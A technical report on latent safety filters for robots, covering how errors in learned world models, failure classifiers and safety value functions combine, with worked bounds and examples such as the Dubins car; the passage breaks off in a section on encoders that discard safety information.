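# How errors in a learned world model, failure classifier and value function combine in safety filters

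## What a latent safety filter is and what a safety claim about it says

A safety filter is software that checks each action a robot's controller proposes and replaces those that would lead to an accident before they reach the motors. Engineers traditionally build such filters for systems whose physics they can describe with equations, mostly to prevent collisions. A latent safety filter works from camera images and replaces the equations with neural networks, so it can be used where nobody can write the equations down. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the method and used it to keep a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles.

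A latent safety filter has three learned parts. A world model predicts what an action will lead to, a failure classifier marks which outcomes count as failures, and a safety value function estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure afterwards. Each is an approximation, and the value function learns from the outputs of the other two. An error in the world model therefore carries over to the value function even if the value function was trained perfectly. What anyone can promise about a robot that relies on the filter depends on how these errors combine.

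### The exact version: a car that cannot brake

The standard small example is the Dubins car, a vehicle that moves forward at a fixed speed and can only steer. In the version that Nakamura and colleagues used, the car drives at 1 m/s, and every 0.05 seconds the controller picks one of three actions: turn left at 1.25 radians per second, turn right at the same rate, or go straight. A round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m sits at the origin. Three numbers make up the state s of the car, namely its position (x, y) and its heading θ, and one step under the turn rate a changes them as follows:

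s_next = f(s, a) = (x, y, θ) + 0.05 · (cos θ, sin θ, a)

The filter also needs a margin function ℓ(s), which is positive when the system has not failed and negative when it has. For the car, one suitable choice is ℓ(s) = x² + y² − 0.5². The states with ℓ(s) < 0 form the failure set, which here is every position inside the obstacle.

In this report, a positive margin or value means safe. Some papers use the opposite sign. For example, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), uses positive values for violations, which swaps every minimum and maximum. This report converts formulas from such papers to its own sign convention.

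The margin alone is a poor guide to what the car should do. With the speed and turn rate above, the tightest circle the car can drive has a radius of 0.8 m, so a car pointing straight at the middle of the obstacle has to start turning about 1.02 m from the centre to avoid hitting it. If the car is still heading straight at the obstacle 0.9 m from the centre, its margin is positive (0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56) and it has 40 cm of free road ahead, but it will crash whatever it does. An action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which no later action avoids disaster. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), a paper on what AI developers can take from control engineering, describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

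The unsafe set consists of the states from which failure is unavoidable. It contains the failure set and is usually larger. In the bag example, the failure set contains the states in which Skittles are already on the table. The unsafe set also includes the state just after the robot has yanked up the bottom of the bag, when slowing down can no longer prevent a spill.

To find the unsafe set, engineers compute a safety value function V(s), the smallest margin that the system will meet from s onwards if it takes the best possible actions. For the car at 0.9 m, the best it can do is turn as hard as possible, which brings it to about 0.40 m from the centre, so V is roughly −0.09. The function satisfies what researchers call the safety Bellman equation:

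V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state one step after taking action a in state s. The inner maximum picks the action with the best future, and the outer minimum takes the worse of that future and the present, since a trajectory is only as safe as its worst moment. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, uses a similar equation with a sum in place of the minimum. A sum is unsuitable here because it would let a stretch of careful driving make up for a crash.

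One can solve the equation by laying a grid over the car's positions and headings, starting with V = ℓ, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every grid point. After n rounds, V accounts for n steps ahead. It takes about nine rounds to show that the car at 0.9 m cannot avoid the obstacle, because even in a hard turn it takes about nine steps to hit it. This kind of analysis is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

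The solution also provides a fallback controller, the safety policy, which always takes the action with the highest next value. The filter lets the task policy (whatever controller is pursuing the task) run unchanged while V is positive and switches to the safety policy when V reaches zero.

### Why a bag of Skittles needs learned parts

None of this carries over directly to the bag. Nobody has a formula for how a soft bag folds around a gripper or how the Skittles slide inside it, so there is no f. There is no obvious ℓ either, since "spilled" is not a distance between two objects. The state is also unavailable because the cameras cannot see inside the bag. Even with all three, the grid would be too large to compute. Its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit of such methods at about six variables.

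The robot does have recordings. For the bag, Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,300 trajectories of camera images and arm movements: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which a person lifted the bag cleanly and 150 in which the person spilled some of the contents. They also ran the whole method, with the same parts, on the Dubins car, because there they could compare the result with the exact answer. For that test, they withheld the equations and gave the filter only pictures and the car's heading.

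### The parts, in the order of training

First, the encoder takes the current observation and the latent state the model had predicted for this moment, and outputs an updated latent state, a vector meant to hold what matters about the scene. For the car, the observation is a 128-by-128-pixel colour image plus the heading, and the latent state has 544 numbers. For the bag, the encoder is DINOv2, a vision network that other researchers had trained on general images. It cuts each picture into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers.

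The dynamics model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The encoder and dynamics model together form the world model. Feeding each prediction back in with another action produces a sequence of predicted latent states without moving the real robot. Researchers call this imagination. Training the world model requires no safety labels. The car's model learned to reconstruct images from 2,000 trajectories of random steering, each at most 100 steps long. The bag's model learned to predict the patch descriptions that DINOv2 produced from the next real frame.

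The failure classifier takes a latent state z and outputs a number ℓ(z), the learned stand-in for the margin function. Its training data are observations with a label, safe or failed. For the car a script assigned the labels from the true position, and for the bag the researchers went through the images by hand. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, explain why the labels are only yes or no: a person can easily see in an image whether the bag has spilled, but can hardly say for every frame how close it is to spilling. The classifier's training loss is

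average over safe examples of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failed examples of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

where δ is a small positive constant. A safe example costs nothing once its output is at least δ, and a failed one costs nothing once its output is at most −δ. Without δ the network could output zero everywhere and have a perfect score. Nothing in the loss asks the output to shrink gradually as a spill comes nearer, so the sign of ℓ(z) has a clear meaning and its size much less of one. The classifier can train alongside the world model, as it did for the car, or after it, as for the bag.

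The safety value function is trained last, entirely on sequences predicted by the world model, so the robot can practise avoiding spills without causing any more. Each sequence starts from a random recorded observation, which the encoder turns into a latent state. The dynamics model then predicts up to 25 steps ahead (1.25 seconds of driving in the car experiment), the classifier computes a margin at each step, and the learning algorithm moves V towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Nakamura and colleagues kept the sequences this short because longer ones drift away from the world model's training data. They started from real observations because an arbitrary latent vector may not correspond to any scene.

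The car has only three actions, so its safety policy can compare them all and choose the safest. The arm can move in infinitely many ways, so a second network is trained alongside V to output the safest action.

For this stage the equation needs a small change. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) points out that repeated updates of the original equation reach the right answer only from a suitable starting guess, which a freshly initialised neural network will not provide. A discount factor γ, a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight, makes the updates converge from any start. Latent safety filters use the version of Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*:

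V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

As γ approaches 1, this equation approaches the original one. In the latent version, z replaces s, the dynamics model replaces f and the classifier replaces ℓ, so every term on the right-hand side is now an estimate. If the dynamics model outputs a probability distribution over next states, an average over that distribution goes inside the maximum.

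### The switching rule

While the robot runs, the filter repeats the same steps many times a second (15 for the arm). The encoder produces the current latent state, the task policy proposes an action, the dynamics model predicts the latent state that would follow, and V scores that prediction. If the score is above a threshold ε, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the safety policy acts. Some later filters skip the prediction at runtime. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a network that scores the current latent state and the proposed action directly.

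In theory ε can be zero. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 for a real arm and 0.4 for a simulated one, and they say practitioners often choose a positive threshold to allow for numerical errors and delays. This is sensible, but it doesn't establish how large the threshold has to be. The scale of V comes from a classifier whose outputs have no physical unit, so 0.3 does not correspond to any number of centimetres or seconds.

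*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, divides every safety filter into a monitor that evaluates commands and an intervention that replaces the bad ones. In a latent safety filter, both can fail. V may miss a danger, or it may detect it in time but hand control to a safety policy that cannot avoid it. The safety policy is learned through the same imagined training as V, so there is no independent reason to trust it.

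The other common way to build such a filter uses a barrier function B, which is non-negative only on safe states and which some action can always keep from falling too fast. In discrete time, this means that from every state some action achieves B(f(s, a)) ≥ αB(s), with α between 0 and 1, so a system that starts with B ≥ 0 can keep B non-negative. These filters make the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies the condition, whereas the switching rule discards the action. The exact safety value function is a barrier function on the states where it is non-negative, but the margin function ℓ generally is not. For example, ℓ is positive for the car at 0.9 m, but no action keeps it positive.

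### Four claims that sound alike

Papers on these filters speak of guarantees, and the word covers at least four different statements.

The strongest safety claim concerns a single starting state, such as "From 1.2 m away and pointing straight at the obstacle, the car will never touch it." It must hold with certainty and for all time. Trial runs can refute it, but only a proof can establish it. The proof is short if the value function is exact. If V(s) ≥ 0, the Bellman equation implies that ℓ(s) ≥ 0, so there is no failure now, and that some action leads to a next state where V ≥ 0 as well. The same argument then applies at every later step, so the car can avoid failure forever by taking such an action each time. A function or set that comes with this kind of proof is called a certificate. The proof requires f, ℓ and V to be exact. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) makes the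 same point about classical methods in general, whose guarantees assume a known dynamics model and a well-specified failure set.

A weaker claim is that if the task policy proposes an unsafe action at a given step, the filter lets it through with a probability of at most, say, 2%. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove a bound of this form in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Their recoverable set contains the states from which one fixed backup policy avoids failure and ends up somewhere it can stay safe. If the system is in that set and the backup really works, the filtered system leaves the set in the next step with a probability of at most the chosen level. The bound relies on a sample of unsafe actions not used in training and on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the old cases and the new one carries no information (as when all come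 independently from one distribution). It requires no proof about the physics of the particular task. The 2% is also an average over the possible samples, so a filter built with an unlucky sample can do worse without its builders knowing.

People who ask whether a robot is safe usually want to know the risk over a whole episode, such as the chance that it spills at some point while lifting this bag. Ganai and colleagues describe a function for this quantity, the probability that a system starting from a given state ever enters the failure set. A bound on the risk of a single step does little to limit this probability. Mootz and colleagues let their simulated robot take up to 60 actions per episode. If each step carries a risk of up to 2%, the simplest bound on the whole episode is 60 times 2%, or 120%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. Even this sum assumes that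 the 2% bound holds at every step, although the situations at step 40 depend on what the filter let through in the first 39.

The natural evidence for an episode claim is complete episodes run with the filter on, each counting as one observation however many steps it has. If episodes are independent, it takes 149 in a row without a failure to support "at most 2%" with 95% confidence. A per-episode bound may limit something other than failures. Cao and Bansal prove a bound that holds with high probability for a new trajectory, but it limits the share of steps at which the world model's prediction error exceeds an allowance, so a trajectory can satisfy it and still end in a collision.

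Finally, some claims bound an average over a long run. Huriot and colleagues adjust their filter's threshold during operation so that the share of steps at which its safety estimate proves too optimistic settles at or below a chosen level. They call this a "soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee". It needs no exchangeability and holds however the data arise, but it does not restrict when the mistakes happen. At 2%, a run of 1,000 steps may contain 20 mistakes, and if they come in a row, the Dubins car covers a metre on bad estimates. The mistakes are also identified by comparing the learned value function with later estimates from the same learned parts, not with actual failures. Ganai and colleagues object similarly that the usual formulation of safe reinforcement learning, which limits the expected total cost of violations, tolerates some violations whenever the limit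 is above zero, so it cannot promise that a system stays safe at every step.

### What the 2025 paper claimed

Nakamura and colleagues offered none of the four as a guarantee. They reported how often their filter worked in tests, and they made two remarks about assurance.

The first remark is that even if the latent Bellman equation had been solved perfectly, any assurance would extend only as far as the recordings and labels from which the world model and classifier had learned. The robot would act optimally to avoid failure in its learned representation of the world, which may differ from the real world. When the car's world model was trained on recordings without any right turns, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. That error made the filter too cautious. Cao and Bansal describe the opposite, dangerous error, in which the world model predicts a harmless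 outcome for an unsafe action and the filter intervenes too late.

The second remark is that the method as it stands lacks formal assurances, because errors can arise in the world model, the failure classifier and the value function, and these errors combine. They left it to future work to determine how an error in one part affects the safety of the whole system. The short proof for the exact car shows where each error enters. A wrong world model replaces f(s, a) with the wrong next state. A wrong classifier changes which states have ℓ < 0, so the proof may guarantee that the robot avoids the wrong states. A value function that only roughly satisfies its equation breaks the step from "safe now" to "some action keeps it safe", by an amount called the Bellman residual.

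## How the three errors combine in the safety value

If we know the largest possible error in the world model, the failure classifier and the value function, a short calculation gives an upper limit on the error in the resulting safety value. The derivation is original to this report, but it uses standard arguments developed for ordinary reinforcement learning about contractions (operations that bring any two functions closer together).

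Two assumptions simplify the analysis. The first is that the dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The second is that the encoder loses no information, so each latent state stands for exactly one physical state, and s can mean either. Real encoders lose information, which adds another error that the next section covers.

The calculation needs four quantities:

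- ε_ℓ is the largest difference between the learned margin and the true one, over all states.
- ε_f is the largest distance between the predicted next state and the actual one, over all states and actions.
- ε_B is the largest Bellman residual. To find it, one puts the learned value function into both sides of the discounted safety Bellman equation, together with the learned margin and dynamics, and takes the largest gap between the two sides.
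- L is a Lipschitz constant of the exact value function, which limits how steep the function is. Moving the state by a distance d changes the value by at most L·d. With L = 2, two states that lie 0.01 apart have values at most 0.02 apart.

### The margin error does not grow

Let T be the operation that takes any candidate value function V and returns the right-hand side of the discounted equation:

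T V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The exact discounted value function is the one that T leaves unchanged. T is monotone, meaning that raising V or ℓ anywhere never lowers the result. Adding a constant c to both V and ℓ adds exactly c to the result, because the two terms contribute (1 − γ)c and γc. Adding c to V alone changes the result by at most γc, because V appears only in the second term. So if two functions differ by at most d, applying T to each gives results that differ by at most γd. This contraction property makes repeated updates converge to the same function from any starting point. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove the contraction property for the safety value of a fixed policy that also faces disturbances.

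Replacing the true margin with the learned one, with everything else unchanged, changes the exact value by at most ε_ℓ, whatever the discount factor and dynamics. If the learned margin were too high by exactly ε_ℓ in every state, the exact value would also rise by exactly ε_ℓ. The learned margin is never higher than this shifted margin, so by monotonicity its value is never higher than the shifted value. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the lower bound.

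The safety value depends on the worst step of a trajectory, not on a sum over all steps, so classifier errors do not add up over time. If a classifier is 0.05 too optimistic at each of 1,000 steps, the worst step looks 0.05 better than it is. An undiscounted sum over the same steps would be too optimistic by 50.

### The other two errors build up

For the dynamics error, let V be the exact value function under the true dynamics f and let W be the exact one under the learned dynamics, both with the same margin. Let T̂ be the version of T that uses the learned dynamics, and let D be the largest difference between W and V. Since W = T̂W and V = TV, going through T̂V gives

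|W − V| ≤ |T̂W − T̂V| + |T̂V − TV| ≤ γD + γLε_f

The first part is the contraction property. In the second part, both operations look up the same function V, but at next states up to ε_f apart, so the values they find differ by at most Lε_f, and the factor γ then applies. The inequality holds in every state, including where the difference is largest, so D ≤ γD + γLε_f. Solving for D gives

D ≤ γLε_f / (1 − γ)

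The residual works the same way. Let V̂ be the trained network and W the exact solution of the equation with the learned margin and the learned dynamics. Then

|V̂ − W| ≤ |V̂ − T̂V̂| + |T̂V̂ − T̂W| ≤ ε_B + γ · (largest difference between V̂ and W)

so the network is at most ε_B/(1 − γ) away from W. To get from the exact value function to the network, one changes the dynamics, then the margin, then replaces the exact solution with the trained one. Adding the three changes gives the bound:

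|V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ ε_ℓ + (γLε_f + ε_B) / (1 − γ)

The division by 1 − γ multiplies the second and third errors by 100 at γ = 0.99. This amplification can actually occur. For example, a cart without brakes starts 1 m from a wall and rolls 1 cm towards it per step, while the model predicts that it stays put. The margin is the distance to the wall in metres and keeps falling at the same rate beyond the wall, so ε_f = 0.01 and L = 1. At γ = 0.99, the model's value for the cart is 1 and the true discounted value is 0.01. The difference is 0.99, exactly the maximum error the formula allows.

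The cart also shows why the bound must grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Without a discount, the model's value for the cart is still 1, but the cart is certain to crash, even if it rolls only a thousandth of a millimetre per step. An arbitrarily small prediction error can therefore make the model rate a state as safe forever when failure is certain, so no bound proportional to ε_f can hold for the undiscounted value in general.

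### A numerical example

Suppose the margin lies between −1 and 1, with ε_ℓ = 0.05, L = 2, ε_f = 0.01 and ε_B = 0.005. None of these errors looks alarming. At γ = 0.99 the bound is

0.05 + (0.0198 + 0.005) / 0.01 = 2.53

Two numbers between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2 anyway, so this bound says nothing. The dynamics error accounts for 1.98 of it and the residual for 0.50. At γ = 0.9 the same errors give

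0.05 + (0.018 + 0.005) / 0.1 = 0.28

The figure of 0.28 could justify a threshold. Because the filter scores the predicted next state instead of the actual one, the error may grow by another Lε_f = 0.02. A score above 0.30 would therefore imply that the proposed action leads to an actual state with a positive discounted value. To reach 0.28 at γ = 0.99, the dynamics error and the residual would both have to be about eleven times smaller.

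The residual can't make the network's value as much too high when failure is close. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation never exceeds the margin, so in a state that has already failed the value can be too high by at most ε_B. One step earlier the limit is ε_B + γε_B, and each further step back adds another discounted term. With a residual of 0.005 and γ = 0.99, if the system will hit the bottom of the margin scale within nine steps whatever it does, the residual can raise the value by about 0.05 rather than 0.50. This tighter limit doesn't apply to errors in the cautious direction. With the same residual, a parked robot with a margin of 1 can get a value of 0.5.

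### The price of a smaller discount factor

Setting γ = 0.9 keeps the bound useful, but the bound compares the network with the exact *discounted* value, which becomes less closely related to safety as γ decreases.

The discounted value is never below the undiscounted one, so discounting errs towards false safe. Substituting the undiscounted value function V into the right-hand side of the discounted equation gives (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γV(s), a weighted average of the margin ℓ(s) and V(s). The margin is never below V(s), so the average isn't either. Because T is monotone, further updates never lower the function.

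The error in the discounted value depends on how distant the failure is. Suppose the margin is 1 for k steps and then −1, and no action can change this. The undiscounted value is −1 from the start. The discounted value is −1 in the failed state, (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ one step earlier, and 1 − 2γ^k k steps earlier. It is positive when γ^k is below one half, which is true from k = 7 for γ = 0.9 and from k = 69 for γ = 0.99. With steps of 0.05 seconds, as in the Dubins car experiment, a filter would detect this failure 0.3 seconds ahead at γ = 0.9 and 3.4 seconds ahead at γ = 0.99.

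The table sets this against the bound from the numerical example.

| γ | Part due to the dynamics error | Part due to the residual | Bound on the value error | Steps before failure from which a doomed state has a positive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 14 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 69 |

The same happens with the doomed Dubins car 0.9 m from the obstacle, whose undiscounted value is about −0.09. Working backwards through the hardest possible turn with the exact equations gives a discounted value of −0.07 for γ = 0.99 and +0.16 for γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9, the state after one more step straight ahead still has a value of +0.10, so a filter with a threshold of zero would let the car drive on even if its world model, classifier and solution of the equation were all perfect.

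A positive threshold helps only a little. In the example with margins of 1 and −1, raising the threshold to 0.3 means the filter starts missing failures 10 steps away instead of 7 at γ = 0.9, and 105 steps away instead of 69 at γ = 0.99. As the number of steps to the failure, k, grows, the value 1 − 2γ^k approaches 1, so a filter with any threshold below 1 misses failures that are far enough away.

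*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma in training, where γ must stay below 1 for stable updates but approach 1 for accurate values. A common compromise is to raise γ during training, as in the paper's baseline, which goes from 0.9 to 0.99. The paper's method follows a recorded trajectory for a random number of steps, n, and takes the worst margin along the way. It uses the network's estimate for the state at the end of that stretch only with probability δ^n, where δ is a constant below 1. A second parameter, λ, sets the length of the stretch, and as λ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted value of the policy under study.

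Chen and colleagues use λ = 0.99, which makes a stretch 100 steps long on average. With δ = 0.95, one of the values they tried, their definitions imply that each update shrinks the difference between two functions to 16% of its size. The residual is then multiplied by about 1.2, compared with 100 for the ordinary equation at γ = 0.99, so errors build up much less. But the method needs trajectories of that length. Chen and colleagues recorded theirs from humanoid robots under a given policy. A latent safety filter would have to generate them with its world model, far beyond the 25 steps at which Nakamura and colleagues stopped. The error would then build up inside the world model, where it is no easier to control.

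### Discounts that keep the sign

Another way out is to discount so that the sign stays right. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, object that earlier discounted formulations got their contraction by altering what the value means, or kept the meaning without an equation that repeated updates can solve. Their value function multiplies a margin that the system meets later by a factor that shrinks with time. They work in continuous time and with the task of reaching a target, and note that avoidance is analogous. In the notation used here, the equation for avoiding failure is

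V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ · max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

In the example with k steps of margin 1 before a failure, the value is −γ^k. This is negative however large k is, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

When the robot has to avoid failure for an unlimited time, a state that is safe forever has a value of exactly zero, because its discounted margins shrink towards zero. The filter then has to distinguish 0 from −γ^k. The exact function has the right sign, but if the network may be wrong by 0.05, the filter can't reliably make this distinction at γ = 0.9 for failures 29 or more steps away. Ganai and colleagues also list this form of the equation, and they report that the version used in latent safety filters has the tighter contraction, which lets learning converge faster.

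This problem disappears if the robot's task is to reach a target safely and ends once it gets there. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines a discounted value for such tasks that is positive exactly where the robot can succeed, for every γ between 0 and 1. Success takes a finite number of steps, so discounting never shrinks its value to zero. Keeping the Skittles in the bag has no such end point unless the designers add one.

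### What a wrong value costs the safety policy

The monitor and the fallback controller both rely on the value function, so a wrong value can cause errors in the monitor and also make the controller choose a wrong action.

Suppose V̂ differs from the exact discounted value by at most ε, and the safety policy always takes the action whose next state has the highest V̂. The network may score the chosen next state ε too high and the best one ε too low. The choice can therefore cost up to 2ε in exact value. The policy may make another such mistake at every later step. If D is the largest total loss, then D ≤ γ(2ε + D), and so

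D ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)

This assumes that the policy knows which state each action leads to. A policy that looks ahead through the learned dynamics compares predicted next states, and the error in each prediction may shift its score by another Lε_f. That adds 2γLε_f/(1 − γ). If the network that proposes a robot arm's safe actions picks one that scores up to η below the best available, that adds another γη/(1 − γ).

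Rao and colleagues point out that the greedy policy is generally a discontinuous function of the values, so a tiny change in the values can completely change the chosen action. A single switch may be harmless. When the Dubins car faces the obstacle head-on, for example, turning left and turning right are equally good. But if errors keep flipping the choice, the car alternates between left and right and drives roughly straight at the obstacle, even though each choice on its own was nearly optimal. The factor 1/(1 − γ) accounts for such sequences.

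With the numbers from the example at γ = 0.9, ε is 0.28 and the loss is at most 5.04 + 0.36 = 5.40, on a scale only 2 wide. Even with perfect lookahead, the bound falls below 2 only if ε is under 0.11 at γ = 0.9, or under about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The bound on the fallback controller is therefore not useful at γ = 0.9, although the bound on the monitor still was.

If the network solves its equation exactly, a different argument gives a tighter bound. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses this argument for ordinary rewards. The learned policy is then the best possible policy inside the model, so the truly best policy can't beat it there. The truly best policy can do better in reality only if the model misjudges one of the two. The loss is therefore at most the model's error about the best policy plus its error about the learned one. When the argument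 is applied to the safety value, each error is at most ε_ℓ + γLε_f/(1 − γ), provided that L also limits the steepness of the model's own value function. At γ = 0.9, this bounds the loss at 2 × (0.05 + 0.18) = 0.46, compared with 4.50 from the step-by-step argument. However, real training leaves some residual, so no trained network meets the condition exactly.

### The simulation lemma

These arguments adapt the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on how a learning program should explore. It compares the value of one policy in two worlds, the real one and a model of it. The value is a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest reward error and ε_T the largest difference between the true and the modelled probabilities of the next state, added up over all possible next states. As Lobel and Parr state it, the lemma is

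|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The lemma's bound differs from the safety bound mostly in units. A discounted sum of rewards can reach 1/(1 − γ), while a safety value stays on the scale of a single margin. The lemma's bound therefore looks much worse, since its reward error grows with 1/(1 − γ) and its transition error with the square of that factor. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes compounding error that grows with the square of the horizon as a major issue in learning models. Dividing the lemma's bound by the maximum sum of rewards gives ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)). The reward error is then unchanged and the transition error grows with 1/(1 − γ), as in the safety bound.

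Lobel and Parr show that the lemma is too pessimistic when γ is large. Its proof assumes that the model can misplace a fresh share of the probability at each step, even when it has none left to misplace. By tracking the share that the model still has right, they obtain the smallest bound that always holds:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For γ = 0.99, exact rewards and ε_T = 0.02, the original lemma limits the error to 99 out of a possible 100, and the improved bound limits it to about 50.

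Neither version is much use for a world model that predicts a single next state, because any wrong prediction gives the true next state a probability of zero. ε_T then takes its maximum value of 2, whether the prediction is off by a millimetre or a metre. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure the error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one prediction into the other. For two single predictions, this is the distance between them, like ε_f.

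If the one-step error is at most Δ, Asadi and colleagues show that the error after n steps is at most Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)). Here K is a Lipschitz constant of the model or of the true dynamics, whichever is smaller. For rewards with a Lipschitz constant K_R, the error in the value is at most

γK_RΔ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK))

This is the dynamics term of the safety bound with L = K_R/(1 − γK), the Lipschitz constant they derive for a value function of summed rewards. They also show that both bounds are exact when the dynamics and rewards are linear, so neither can be tightened without further assumptions.

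Their results suggest keeping K small during training. Asadi and colleagues tried this on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, by limiting the size of the model's weights. They trained policies inside the resulting models and tested those policies on the actual tasks. Models with an intermediate Lipschitz constant gave the best policies. A tight limit improves the bound, but it can prevent the model from fitting the real dynamics, which raises Δ.

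### Why the bound is hard to use

To apply the safety bound to a real filter, someone would have to supply its four inputs, and each causes trouble.

The errors ε_ℓ, ε_f and ε_B are maxima over all states and, for the dynamics, over all actions. The largest error found by testing a model on samples is only a lower bound on the true maximum. The latent state for the Skittles bag has 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers per picture, so no feasible sample covers the space. Sampling-based verification, covered in a later section, replaces the maximum with a statement that holds for most states.

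The constant L may not exist. In the safety equation, suppose the margin has the Lipschitz constant L_ℓ and the dynamics have the constant L_f, with L_f at least 1. Repeated updates then keep the value function's constant at or below

L = L_ℓ(1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f)

as long as γL_f is below 1. Li and colleagues prove a result with the same condition for their own value function. For the Dubins car, counting metres and radians alike, L_f is about 1.025, so the formula gives a finite L only for γ below about 0.975. At γ = 0.9, L is 1.3 times L_ℓ, at 0.97 it is 5.5 times L_ℓ, and at 0.99 the formula gives no limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the car's value function may be well behaved all the same.

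Some value functions are discontinuous. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with x_next = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), where the controller picks u between −1 and 1 and a disturbance d lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The system has to get below −1 without falling to −2. It succeeds from any x between −2 and 0.5, but from 0.5 upwards the worst disturbance prevents it. The undiscounted value is discontinuous at 0.5, where a filter has to decide whether to intervene. Nakamura and colleagues assume only that the dynamics are bounded, not that they are Lipschitz continuous. This is enough for the discounted equation to have a single solution, but not for step two of the bound.

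One can rearrange the derivation so that L belongs to the trained network. L is then finite for common network designs, and Asadi and colleagues list limits for the usual building blocks. But if the exact value function has a jump, a continuous network's error near it must be at least half the size of the jump. The formula must then give an error at least this large, through either a large L or one of the error terms.

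Because the classifier's scale is arbitrary, ε_ℓ has no natural definition until someone assigns values to the true margin. Multiplying the classifier's output by ten multiplies the margin and every term of the bound by ten, so a bound of 0.28 is meaningful only relative to the values the filter produces. The classifier's training also encourages its output to jump from δ to −δ at the edge of the failure set, which makes L_ℓ large where it matters most. A classifier that is confidently wrong about the sign in a single state has a large ε_ℓ, even if it is right everywhere else.

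In the one test where Nakamura and colleagues could compare the filter with an exact solution, the combined effect of the errors was far smaller than the worst case allows. They trained one value function on the car's true state, dynamics and margin, and another on the learned world model and classifier, with the same algorithm and settings. The first misjudged 1.9% of states (1.1% false safe and 0.8% false unsafe). The second misjudged 2.4%, but fewer were false safe (0.3% false safe and 2.1% false unsafe). When both safety policies started from 250 states from which the exact controller stays safe, the policy trained on the true state avoided the obstacle from 246 of them, and the one trained on the world model from 240. These are averages for a car with three state variables and three actions, and the training data covered its small arena well. They don't measure the error in the worst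 state, which is what the bound limits.

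## Safety information that the encoder discards

The bound on the safety value depends on the assumption that each latent state represents exactly one physical state. Real encoders map many physical states to the same latent state. If some of these physical states are safe and others are not, the filter must treat them the same way, no matter how accurate the world model is.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track 4 m long. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity therefore keeps everything needed to predict its next output but loses the cart's position. The researchers ran the same controller from two starting states with the pole at the same angle. One cart started at rest in the middle of the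 track and ran off one end after 9.0 seconds. The other started 1.5 m from the middle at 0.5 m/s and ran off the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. The latent states in the two runs were identical throughout.

The fiber of a latent state is the set of all physical states that the encoder maps to it. In this example, each fiber contains every position and speed that the cart can have.

### How the information gets lost

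Sometimes the sensors never record the safety information. An ordinary colour image doesn't show how hot a pan is, for example. In other cases the image contains the information but the encoder discards it. A better encoder can recover the information only if it is in the image.

In their separate study of how many safe actions filters refuse, Mootz and colleagues found an encoder that discarded information about an obstacle visible in its camera images. A planner pushes a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The encoder receives two camera images that show the block, along with the ball's position and velocity. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and the same push, moving only the block, so that the push caused a collision in one scene but not in the other. The filter refused the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the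 other 116, so it accepted 116 pushes that caused collisions.

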